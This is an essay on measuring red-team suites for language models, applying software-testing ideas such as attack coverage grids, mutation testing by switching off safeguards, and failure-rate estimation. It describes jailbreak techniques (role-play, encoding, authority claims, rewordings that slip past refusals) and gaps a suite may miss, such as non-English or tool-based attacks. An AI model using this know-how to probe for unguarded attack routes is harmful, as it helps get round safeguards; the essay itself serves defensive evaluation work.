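*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) tested the link between coverage and fault detection on five large Java programs. The researchers drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the tests each program's developers had written. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with a small deliberate fault) that it detected.

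When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, suites with higher statement coverage detected more mutants, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. Much of this correlation arose because bigger suites both cover more code and detect more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. It fell to about zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage is a poor target and doesn't show that a suite is good.

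*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, addressed a different question and so reached another result. It compared suites across many open-source projects, as a developer with only one suite to judge might want to do, and found that statement coverage best predicted mutant detection among the kinds of coverage it measured.

Holmes later joined authors from the other side in a reply to both. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object that random suites of a fixed size don't resemble what developers write. Developers raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests constant removes much of the way coverage could help. On 231 real faults, picking tests one at a time and keeping each one that covered something new found more faults than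 picking the same number at random. Once the tests had covered everything they could, adding tests that detected new mutants found more faults than starting again on coverage.

These results are compatible because coverage helps testers choose which test to add next, even though it is a poor measure of how good a finished suite is. A red team can use coverage in the same way if it has a defined set of attacks to measure coverage against.

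### Counting cells in an attack suite

A language model has no statements that correspond to its refusals, but a red team can partition the attacks. Suppose it sorts them by:

- harm category (10 values)
- technique, such as role-play or encoding (10)
- language (5)
- number of turns (one or several)
- tool access (with or without)

This grid has 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 2,000 cells. The numbers are invented, and a real team would first remove any combinations that can't occur.

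Suppose the invented suite from the previous section, which sent 100 goals through ten templates, has ten goals in each of ten harm categories. Six of the templates are role-plays, two demand a structured format, one encodes the text and one claims special authority. All are in English, take a single turn and give the model no tools. The 1,000 prompts therefore cover four techniques in ten harm categories, which is 40 cells, or 2% of the grid.

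Filling all 2,000 cells may be impractical, so software testers often count pairs of values instead, such as "fraud with role-play" or "Swahili with tool access". This grid has only 304 pairs, and covering them gives the team a chance to notice failures that occur only when two features combine, like a role-play that works only in Swahili.

| Invented suite | Prompts | Cells filled (of 2,000) | Pairs covered (of 304) |
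|---|---|---|---|
| Ten English templates | 1,000 | 40 (2%) | 85 (28%) |
| The same, plus a seventh English role-play | 1,100 | 40 (2%) | 85 (28%) |
| The same ten, plus a Swahili role-play with several turns and tools | 1,100 | 50 (2.5%) | 121 (40%) |
| Prompts chosen to cover every pair | 100 | 100 (5%) | 304 (100%) |

The seventh English role-play template adds 100 prompts but covers no new pairs, while the Swahili template covers 36 new pairs with the same number of prompts. A team that chose its prompts for coverage could cover every pair with a tenth of the original number.

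The 100-prompt suite would still be weak evidence that a model is safe, because it tries most pairs only once or a few times. A single cell can also contain both successful and failed attacks. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but answered a reworded version that named another group, and did so again in four repeats. Both requests would fall into the same cell of the grid above.

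The percentages also depend on how finely the team divides the grid. Splitting "role-play" into five kinds would lower the coverage with the same prompts, so two suites are comparable only on the same grid. Coverage also counts every cell equally, whether attackers use it daily or never. Weighting cells by use is part of estimating failure rates.

### How many independent tests are there?

Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated attacks. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for a similar problem, which arises when they interview many people from the same few villages. If there are n prompts in total, m prompts per template, and a correlation ρ between the results of two prompts that share a template, the effective number of independent tests is roughly:

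n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of tests is n when ρ is 0, because sharing a template makes no difference, and equals the number of templates when ρ is 1, because each template's prompts all give the same result.

In the invented suite, template A succeeded on 80 of its 100 goals and the other nine templates succeeded on four or five each. This gives a ρ of about 0.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or 20, independent tests. The standard error of the 12% ASR is therefore about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the prompts are treated as independent.

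Adding goals to each template barely helps. With 1,000 goals for each of its ten templates, the suite would have 10,000 prompts but still be equivalent to only about 20 independent tests. If the team instead wrote 100 templates and tried each on ten goals, the suite would have only 1,000 prompts but, at the same ρ, be equivalent to about 180 independent tests.

This correction applies when generalising to other templates of the same sort. A developer who only wants to know how these ten templates perform on similar goals doesn't need it, though the results for each goal may still be correlated across templates. The correction also doesn't make the templates a fair sample of those attackers will write.

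Whether to count prompts or templates matters most when no attack succeeds. If none of the 1,000 prompts had succeeded, a reader might count 1,000 passes in Hamlet and Taylor's sense. But if prompts from the same template all succeed or fail together, the result is closer to ten passes.

### Coverage inside the model

The grid describes attacks without looking at what happens inside the model. Researchers have also tried to measure coverage from the model's internal activity, much as software testers measure how many of a program's statements their tests run. For small neural networks, they usually used neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates strongly.

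Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five coverage criteria on four language models that are now old. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries, then added either 500 rewordings of those queries or 500 jailbreak prompts. Under a good criterion, coverage should barely rise for the rewordings and rise clearly for the jailbreaks. In the models' attention layers, basic neuron coverage rose by 3% for the rewordings and 15% for the jailbreaks. But a criterion that counts distinct patterns of top neurons rose by 33% in both cases, the same percentage by which the number of prompts increased.

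Two of the four models had no safety training, and coverage rose for jailbreaks in those too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and more varied outputs of attack prompts may be part of the reason. If so, an unusual template would raise coverage even if it had no connection to the model's safeguards.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to fix this by ignoring most of the model's activity. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and use principal component analysis to find 64 main directions along which its internal state varies. They treat these directions as safety concepts. Six criteria then measure how much of this smaller space a test suite reaches. One of them, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of all pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. It is the internal counterpart of counting pairs in the grid.

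The criteria were tested by adding different kinds of prompts to a base suite of harmful requests. The table gives the rise in coverage, averaged across three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using requests from two public benchmarks.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
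| Rewordings of existing ones | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC's clear advantage over the neuron criteria is that harmless and reworded prompts add little to its coverage. Under the neuron criteria, a team could have raised its coverage most by adding harmless requests. RACC's advantage on jailbreaks is less consistent. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC coverage only slightly more than additional plain requests did, and they raised coverage under the neuron criteria by a larger amount.

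RACC also helped with choosing tests. Wei and colleagues used coverage to select half of the batches from a pool in which 70% of the attack attempts had failed. The batches selected by RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. This fits with what Chen and colleagues found for ordinary software. The result doesn't establish that a suite with a high score leaves few failures undiscovered, which someone using the score to grade a suite would want to know.

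The score also depends on the choice of the first 100 prompts. When Wei and colleagues drew them from only two harm categories, suites about other harms scored 25% lower than suites about those two. They present this as a strength, since the score responds to the harms the tester chose. But a tester who forgets a harm when choosing those prompts can get a high score without testing for it. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which outside red teams don't have for most commercial models.

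### Covering what the developer has claimed

Moshood and colleagues take their list of what to cover from the developers' own system cards (published safety reports). In the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they found 56 safety claims about self-harm, violent content and bias, of which 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the rest were about internal workings or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.

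They then checked 97 prompts from SorryBench against the 29 testable claims. A prompt had to bear on the behaviour a claim described, not just the same general harm. Only 17 of the claims had even one suitable prompt. It would be true to report that this benchmark covers violent content, but readers wouldn't know that it has no prompts testing the other 12 claims.

Each model refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Moshood and colleagues generated 1,836 variations, for instance by paraphrasing or swapping one identity group for another. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original seemed to comply with the variation. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of these; in 159 of the flagged cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in most of the others the model hadn't really complied. Even so, the 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine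 claims the team could check by looking for refusals.

Six out of nine is less alarming than it sounds, because a single success can contradict a broad claim. Successes were rare, appearing for 11 of the 167 eligible combinations of model and original prompt. The matching also involved judgement. The slur request, for example, counted against a claim based on a test of bias in question answering, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on when to look for a refusal. People reviewed only the flagged cases, so successes that the judges missed may have gone uncounted.

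This criterion gives developers an incentive to claim less, because fewer claims are easier to cover. All 25 of the GPT-5.5 claims that the team identified were about violent content, so a suite could cover them all without including anything on self-harm. An outside tester would do better to use the claims alongside a grid of harms that the developer didn't write.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

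A team has to prepare its grids, calibration prompts and lists of claims before testing starts, so they can't show that the suite is missing an attack based on a trick nobody has thought of. To learn anything about such attacks, the team has to look at how quickly its testing is still finding new ones.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species their traps have missed. Marcel Böhme has applied their methods to software testing by treating each new program behaviour that a test reveals as a new species. In red teaming, a species is a family of successful attacks that rely on the same trick.

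Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team collects 200 successful attacks, each devised separately, and sorts them into families as it goes. A discovery curve plots the number of families against the number of attacks:

| Successful attacks so far | Families found | New families in the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 | 21 | 7 |
| 150 | 26 | 5 |
| 200 | 30 | 4 |

The curve is flattening but still rising. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates its final slope. If f1 of the n attacks belong to families seen exactly once, the chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is about f1/n. If there are 200 attacks and 12 of the 30 families have a single member, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

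One way to see why this works is to set aside one of the 200 attacks at random and check whether its family appears among the other 199. It will appear unless the attack was the family's only member, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The 6% is the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to an undiscovered family. There could be one such family that accounts for the full 6%, or hundreds that are each very rare. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides attacks into families, because finer divisions create more families with a single member. Judge errors can inflate it too, since a response wrongly marked as a success may look like a family of its own. If five of the 12 single-member families were errors of this kind, the estimate would fall to 7/195, or 3.6%.

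Most importantly, the estimated chance that the next attack will belong to a new family applies only if the same testers draw that attack in the same way, with the same tools, habits and languages, against the same model. A team that writes only English role-plays will eventually stop finding new families of them, and its estimate will approach zero even though a Swahili speaker might still find a new family of attacks on the first afternoon.

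Template suites are an extreme case. If we put the 120 successes in the invented suite into the formula and treated each template as a family, every family would have several members and the estimate would be exactly zero. That is correct but useless, because it means only that sending the same ten templates again won't produce a new one. The count must include only attacks that people or programs devised separately, regardless of how many goals each was tried on.

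A second team can test whether an estimate holds for attacks the first team didn't write. After the first team's 200 attacks, another 50 drawn in the same way should include about three from new families. If 50 successful attacks from the second team include ten, that is far more than luck would explain. In that case, the first team had nearly exhausted its own ideas, and its flattening curve was weak evidence about what other people could find.

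## Mutation testing: would the suite notice a weaker safeguard

The second team exposed gaps in the first team's suite by thinking of different attacks. A developer can also look for gaps by weakening the system on purpose and rerunning the suite, which software testers call mutation testing. If the developer switches off a filter and the attack success rate stays at 12%, either the filter was doing nothing or the suite wasn't testing it.

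### Planting faults in a program

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and plants one small fault in each, for instance by deleting a statement or changing "less than" to "greater than". The tester runs the test suite on each copy, called a mutant. If any test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite has detected ("killed") the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant has survived.

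*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on software testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The function returns a if a is less than b, and otherwise returns b. Consider three mutants:

- One returns a if a is *greater* than b. A test with the numbers 1 and 2 detects it, because the mutant returns 2.
- One always returns b. The same test detects it, but a test with 2 and 1 doesn't, because b happens to be the right answer.
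- One returns a if a is less than *or equal to* b. No test can detect it, because when the numbers are equal it doesn't matter which one the function returns.

The last mutant is equivalent to the original, so testers leave it out. The mutation score is the share of the remaining mutants that the suite detects. The score is 100% for a suite containing only the test with 1 and 2, and 50% for a suite containing only the test with 2 and 1.

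No general method can identify every equivalent mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Mutants that are too easy to detect are also a problem. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls a mutant useful only if it behaves differently from the original on a small subset of tests, since a program that fails every test cannot be used to tell which suite is better.

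### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Two assumptions connect these small faults to the ones programmers make by accident. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a faulty program is usually close to a correct one, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues put it in an early account of the method. The second, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, is the coupling effect, meaning that tests that uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones.

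In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They recreated each bug by undoing its fix, then compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, adding that test should raise the mutation score. The score rose in 362 of 480 comparisons (75%), while statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%).

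73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test exposing the bug also detected a mutant the other tests had missed. Stronger or additional kinds of planted fault could have represented another 32 bugs. Just and colleagues found no kind that could represent the remaining 63, about 17% of the total. Most of these came from a wrong algorithm, which no small edit to the correct program would produce.

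This is good evidence for mutation testing, with some limits. All five programs were well tested, and the 357 bugs were those the researchers could reproduce and isolate from 1,179 candidate fixes. An earlier study of a single program had found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites later work at Google and on a larger set of Java bugs that supports the link. The coverage study by Inozemtseva and Holmes also depends on this link, since they counted mutants instead of real faults.

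### Changing the prompts or changing the system

Red teams usually use the word "mutation" for something other than a planted fault. Moshood and colleagues, for example, use it for their reworded prompts, which are new tests for the same model. These tests may find new failures, but they can't produce a mutation score because there is no planted fault to detect.

Classical mutation testing keeps the tests the same and changes the system. A red team would send its existing prompts to a copy of the system with a weaker safeguard. If more attacks succeed on that copy, the suite can detect the weaker safeguard. Rewording the prompts instead tests the system, and a successful attack shows that the system has a weakness. A team can do both, but readers can't tell which it did if the report includes only the phrase "we used mutation testing".

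### What researchers have mutated so far

Researchers have applied mutation testing to neural networks since 2018. Some plant faults before training, such as mislabelled data or a wrong learning rate, and then retrain the network. Others alter the trained network, for instance by blocking some of its units. Because training is partly random, even two correct copies can give different answers. DeepCrime, a tool described in *DeepMetis* (2021), therefore trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default and compares the two groups statistically. Even these results can be inconsistent, according to *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

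Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds of mutant with real bugs from four public collections. Tests that detected mutants with faults planted before training were more likely to detect the real bugs too. These mutants are slow to make, though, because each one needs its own training run. *MuFF* (2025) presents a tool that alters trained networks instead, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it is about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Developers of language models have an option that needs no extra training, since they usually keep checkpoints (saved copies from earlier in training), and a checkpoint from before the last round of refusal training is already a mutant of this kind.

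*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) mutates the rules that govern how several language-model agents share work and tools. In one workflow, for airline customer service, the agent that answers common questions must not change anyone's seat. A mutant removes that ban. Most customers would still get correct answers, so a test that checks only whether the agents complete their tasks is likely to miss the change.

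Kahani and Bagherzadeh built three test suites to imitate common testing practice and ran them on ten workflows. The suites detected 40% to 56% of the 177 mutants that could lead an agent to make a forbidden tool call. A fourth suite detected all of them by construction, because it deliberately tried every forbidden call. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, since all the agents ran on one small model and the three suites were simplified stand-ins for real ones. But the three suites missed mutants for a more general reason, which is that agents seldom take a forbidden action nobody asks for, even when the ban is gone.

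*Deletion Is Not Substitution*, a 2026 study, comes closer to red-teaming. It mutates one stage of a gateway that screens an AI system's tool calls for prompt injection, and treats a benchmark as the test suite. The mutants replace the stage's verdicts with a constant answer, with random answers at the same rate, or with its own verdicts shuffled among inputs. A mutant counts as detected if its benchmark results differ significantly from the original's. According to the study, an undetected mutant doesn't always indicate a weak benchmark, because the original stage may have had little effect on accuracy.

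Neither study scores a suite of jailbreak templates, and no published study appears to have done so. The procedure below is therefore a proposal.

### A mutation score for a red-team suite

The developer lists the system's safeguards and makes copies of the system, each with one safeguard removed or weakened. The red team runs the same suite on the original and every copy, with the same goals, templates, attempt limit and judge. It then counts the copies on which the attack success rate rises by more than chance would explain.

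Suppose a developer does this with the invented suite of ten English templates and 100 goals, which has an ASR of 12% on the original system. The results in this table are also invented.

| Mutant | ASR | Does the suite detect it? | Do attacks aimed at the missing safeguard succeed more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter switched off | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint from before the last refusal training | 21% | Yes | Yes |
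| System prompt cut to half its length | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Filter for non-English text switched off | 12% | No | Yes |
| Limits on tool use removed | 12% | No | Yes |
| Duplicate keyword filter switched off | 12% | No | No |

The suite detects three of the six mutants. One of the other three weakens a filter that blocks only what another filter already blocks, so the team excludes it as equivalent. The mutation score is therefore three out of five, or 60%.

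The last column is necessary because the suite's own results can't show which mutants are equivalent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a statistical version of mutation testing for AI agents, suggests presuming that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials find no significant difference between it and the original. But if the team used the suite's own prompts for those trials, every mutant the suite missed would count as equivalent, and the suite would always score 100%. Kiele and colleagues avoided this problem in ordinary software by checking mutants against separate suites with 35 to 80 times as many tests. A red team could instead write a few dozen attacks aimed at each missing safeguard, such as requests in Swahili if the non-English filter is missing.

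A duplicate filter may still matter when the main filter fails, so the team could add a mutant with both switched off.

The surviving mutants are often more useful than the score. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, calls each survivor "a specific, named gap" in the tests. In his second experiment, a language model that saw the surviving mutants wrote tests that detected an average of 78% of them. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, had one model write tests while another wrote mutants to evade them. The resulting tests improved the detection rate for real faults by 8.56% over the best earlier method that used a language model. Based on the survivors in the invented case, the team should add templates in other languages and templates that involve tools. It should then calculate the new score with different mutants, because it wrote the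 new templates to catch the old ones.

A developer could inflate the score by choosing easy mutants. Stripping out all of a model's safety training would probably raise the ASR on any suite, so detecting that mutant is little evidence that the suite is sensitive. Slightly loosening a filter's threshold is a harder test. Kiele and colleagues found that letting a language model see the existing tests made it much better at planting faults those tests would miss. On one set of programming problems, 88% of its faults passed the existing tests but failed a larger suite, compared with 12% when it couldn't see the tests. Someone who knows the red-team suite could similarly use that knowledge to choose which safeguards to weaken, but a score on those mutants isn't comparable with a score on ordinary ones.

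A high score makes later results easier to interpret. If the suite reliably detects the loss of each listed safeguard, an unchanged 12% attack success rate on next month's version is reasonable evidence that none of those safeguards has broken. With the suite that scored 60%, the filter for non-English text could have stopped working without anyone noticing.

### Telling a weaker safeguard from luck

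An ordinary program usually gives the same output every time, so one changed test result is enough to detect a mutant. A language model's replies vary, so its ASR can change even when the system hasn't. *AgentAssay* therefore includes a rule that counts a mutant as detected if the difference in pass rates is both statistically significant and at least as large as a preset minimum. The minimum matters because, with enough prompts, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

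Take the system prompt cut to half its length, which raised the ASR from 12% to 15%. If the 1,000 prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0153

The rise of 0.03 is about 2.0 standard errors (z ≈ 2.0). A one-sided test for a rise at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.645, so the suite detects the mutant, but only narrowly. If the true rates are 12% and 15%, a repeat of the whole test would miss the mutant about 37% of the time.

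To detect this mutant 80% of the time, the expected rise has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or about 2.49 in total. With n prompts per version, this requires:

n = 2.49² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.03² ≈ 1,600

*AgentAssay* gives the same formula in general form. Detecting the mutant with 90% probability takes about 2,200 prompts per version. Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Detecting a rise from 12% to 13% with 80% probability would take about 13,500.

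These figures assume independent prompts. If the team tested each version with its own ten templates, clustering would make the 1,000 prompts equivalent to only about 20 independent tests, and the z-score for a rise from 12% to 15% would fall from 2.0 to about 0.3. With that much clustering, the team would need roughly 800 templates, with 100 goals each, to get the equivalent of 1,600 independent tests.

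Sending the same prompts to both versions avoids much of this problem, because a template that works well raises both rates. The team can then use McNemar's test, as *Deletion Is Not Substitution* does. This test uses only the prompts whose result changed. Suppose 50 prompts fail on the original and succeed on the mutant, while 20 do the reverse. The ASR still rises from 12% to 15%, but z is now (50 − 20) / √70, or about 3.6.

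The changes may be concentrated in a few templates. If one template jumps from 5% to 35% on 100 goals and the other nine don't change, the average rise across templates is 3 points with a standard error of 3 points. That is weak evidence (z = 1.0) that the mutant is more vulnerable to templates in general. But the mutation score measures only whether *this* suite detects the mutant, and the jump in one template is enough to show that it does. The team should test each template separately as well as the overall rate, and correct for multiple comparisons.

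Testers should also compare the original system with itself a few times. At the 5% level, about one in 20 of these comparisons will show a significant difference by chance, and a higher rate would suggest a problem with the test setup. In Otterson's study, an unnoticed limit on output length cut off the more verbose model's replies and produced an apparent difference between two models, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. A shortened system prompt could cause a similar error in a red-team test by making replies longer.

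### Invented weaknesses and past regressions

A developer can easily create a mutant by switching off a filter, but real safeguards may fail less obviously. An update meant to make a model more helpful might weaken its refusals on one topic in one kind of conversation. If the mutants don't resemble failures like these, catching 90% of them is weak evidence that the suite would catch real ones.

The bias could go in either direction. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by simple rules resembled real faults, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Choosing mutants from a list of common faults only partly helps. *TensorMutation* (2026) reports that its mutation rules imitate at least one type of fault in 54 of 67 real faulty deep-learning programs. This shows that the rules cover common mistakes, but it doesn't show that the same tests would detect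 both the mutants and the real faults.

A better reply to the objection is to test the suite on past regressions, when a safeguard really did get worse. Just and colleagues obtained their 357 real bugs this way, by undoing the fixes. Suppose a March update led a model to answer weapons questions that it had refused in February, and a customer reported the problem. The developer can restore the March version, or reverse the fix in the current one, and see whether the suite's ASR rises.

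The developer should leave out regressions that the suite itself uncovered, since the suite would probably detect them again. Regressions reported by customers and outside researchers are better, though they still include only weaknesses that somebody found. There may also be few usable cases. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated deep-learning collections, and an old safeguard may be just as hard to restore. Outside red teams usually can't restore one because they lack access to the developer's earlier checkpoints and filters.

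Neither kind of mutant represents a safeguard that nobody has built. A new jailbreak can succeed while every existing filter and refusal works as designed, so a suite with a perfect mutation score could still miss it. Similarly, 63 of the Java bugs had no suitable mutant.

Developers should report the scores for invented mutants and past regressions separately. If a suite detects nine of ten invented mutants but only four of ten past regressions, the invented mutants were probably too easy to detect, and the regression score is the better guide to what the suite would miss.

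## From test failures to failure rates in use

A test suite that catches every past regression can reveal a broken safeguard, but it can't show how many conversations go wrong each day. That number depends on both what people send and how the system responds. Engineers who build telephone exchanges, aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems have faced the same problem for decades, and their methods start with a description of how the system is used.

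### The operational profile

An operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in real use. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, made it a standard tool of software reliability. A slide from Musa (1999) shows the start of a profile for a telephone service, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and faxes 15%. The probabilities in the full profile add up to 1.

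With a profile in hand, an assessor can define the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

pfd = Σ Q(x) × F(x)

The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses this formula for programs that always give the same output for the same input. A language model may fail on one attempt and not the next with the same input, so F(x) becomes the elicitation probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1. As the number of demands grows, the deployment failure rate approaches the pfd.

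Nobody can list every possible conversation, so assessors sort conversations into kinds, multiply each kind's share of the traffic by its failure rate, and add up the results. This works if the failure rate for each kind comes from typical examples of that kind.

A tester can also skip the sum by drawing demands at random from the profile and counting the share that fail. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, call this statistical testing, and regard its direct support for reliability estimates as unique to it. Putting a confidence interval around the share takes some further assumptions, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out:

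- Each demand is an independent draw from the same profile.
- The system's configuration stays fixed, and the system resets between demands.
- The judge identifies failures accurately.

If all three assumptions hold, the test is like tossing a biased coin, and the standard binomial interval applies. A template suite violates the first assumption because its designers choose the prompts and reuse each wrapper many times. The second fails if the provider updates the model during the test, or if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. No real judge fully satisfies the third assumption.

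### Finding more failures without delivering a more reliable system

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing. Debug testing looks for inputs that are likely to fail, so that programmers can fix the causes. Operational testing draws inputs from the operational profile and waits for failures to occur. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons and operational testing to the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner tries to see something like everyday driving. A learner who stalls often in a lesson on hill starts won't necessarily stall as often in everyday driving.

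Running attack templates is debug testing. Its supporters might argue that finding more failures is the best way to make the system safer. Frankl and colleagues tested that argument mathematically, comparing testing methods by the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that remains after programmers fix every failure the tests exposed. They assumed that each fix removes the whole weakness and creates no new ones, which is optimistic even for ordinary software.

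If the program has just one weakness, the reply is sound. Suppose a real demand hits the weakness with probability q and a debug test hits it with probability d. After T tests, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is q(1 − d)^T with debug testing and q(1 − q)^T with operational testing. Debug testing gives the lower expected pfd whenever d is larger than q, which a competent red team should easily achieve.

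When a system has several weaknesses, debug testing can reduce failures less than testing on samples of real use. Frankl and colleagues describe cases like the following, for which the numbers are invented. A chatbot has a weakness that appears only in elaborate role-plays and affects one conversation in 100,000. It also gives a careless answer to a common question, which affects one conversation in 100. A red team runs 50 role-play tests, each with a 50% chance of hitting the weakness, and 50 tests on ordinary conversations. It is almost certain to find the role-play weakness but has only about a 40% chance of finding the careless answer. Another team draws all 100 of its tests from real use and has a 63% chance of finding the careless answer. If both teams fix what they find, the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.61% after the red team's tests and 0.37% after the other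 team's.

Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare", because the testing seems to go well and does almost no good.

They also gave a numerical example in which the result depends on how good the tester's hunches are. A program has one large weakness that makes it fail on 1% of real demands, and five small ones that each make it fail on 0.1%. Its pfd is 1.5%, and the team can reach the target of 1.0% by fixing either the large weakness or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. The debug tester aims one at each weakness. The test aimed at the large weakness has a 1% chance of hitting it, and the table gives results for three levels of skill at hitting the small ones.

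| Method | Finds at least one failure | Reaches the target | Average pfd afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug testing, 100% chance of hitting each small weakness | 100% | 100% | 0.99% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance | 96.9% | 4.1% | 1.24% |

(For the tester who never misses a small weakness, the paper prints an average of 0.10%, but its own assumptions give 0.99%.)

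At a 50% hit rate, the debug tester finds a failure nearly every time but reaches the target less often than an operational tester, who usually finds none. Debug testing still gives a lower average probability of failure on demand (pfd), so the choice of method depends partly on whether the team has to meet a fixed target or just wants an improvement.

The amount of testing a team can do also matters. In another of their examples, a program has one weakness that causes a failure once in 1,000 demands and 19 that each do so once in 10,000. Debug testing is good at finding the first and almost useless for the rest. After 400 tests, operational testing is slightly more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves a lower average pfd (0.226% against 0.250%). The average pfds are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the pfd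 to 0.07%, while debug testing leaves it at 0.19% because it still misses the small weaknesses.

The case for red-teaming is strongest for failures that random sampling would almost never find. If a weakness affects one conversation in 10 million, 10,000 random conversations have a 0.1% chance of exposing it. A red team whose attacks trigger it once in 100 tries would almost certainly find it in 10,000 tests. Frankl and colleagues accept that for such failures, debug testing is the only method with some hope of improving the system, though it can't show how reliable the system has become.

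Their comparison also measures a weakness's importance only by how often it causes a failure. They suggest analysing each level of severity separately, which would keep a rare but dangerous failure, such as the pathogen role-play described earlier, from being hidden by the average.

An average can also hide how much the results vary between programs. A follow-up paper, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998), illustrates this with two hypothetical testing methods. The first leaves an average failure rate of 1.0%, but has a 4% chance of leaving a program with a rate above 2.5%. The second leaves an average of 1.5%, but has less than a 0.1% chance of leaving a program above 2.5%. A cautious buyer might well prefer the second. After allowing for this variation, Pizza and Strigini found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier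 studies had.

### Faults that take 5,000 years to appear

The best-known evidence that some software faults cause failures far more often than others comes from Edward Adams, who studied nine large IBM software products in 1984. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of running. People could observe these faults because many customers ran the same software. Across 5,000 machines, one such fault would cause a failure about once a year. Adams could work out the rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so had usage records. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most collections of software faults have no such records.

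Zhao illustrates the problem with counting bugs. Removing 100 faults that each appear once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. Reports of "100 bugs fixed" and "one bug fixed" would both be accurate, but they would wrongly suggest that the first effort prevented more failures.

Counts of successful jailbreaks have the same problem. Readers can infer little about a new model's failure rate from a report that it resists 40 of last year's 50 jailbreaks, unless the report also includes how many people used each one.

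### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a team draws n conversations at random from the operational profile and finds no failures. The estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero, but that is no reason to believe the true value is zero. It is better to ask how high the pfd could be before finding no failures in n conversations would be surprising.

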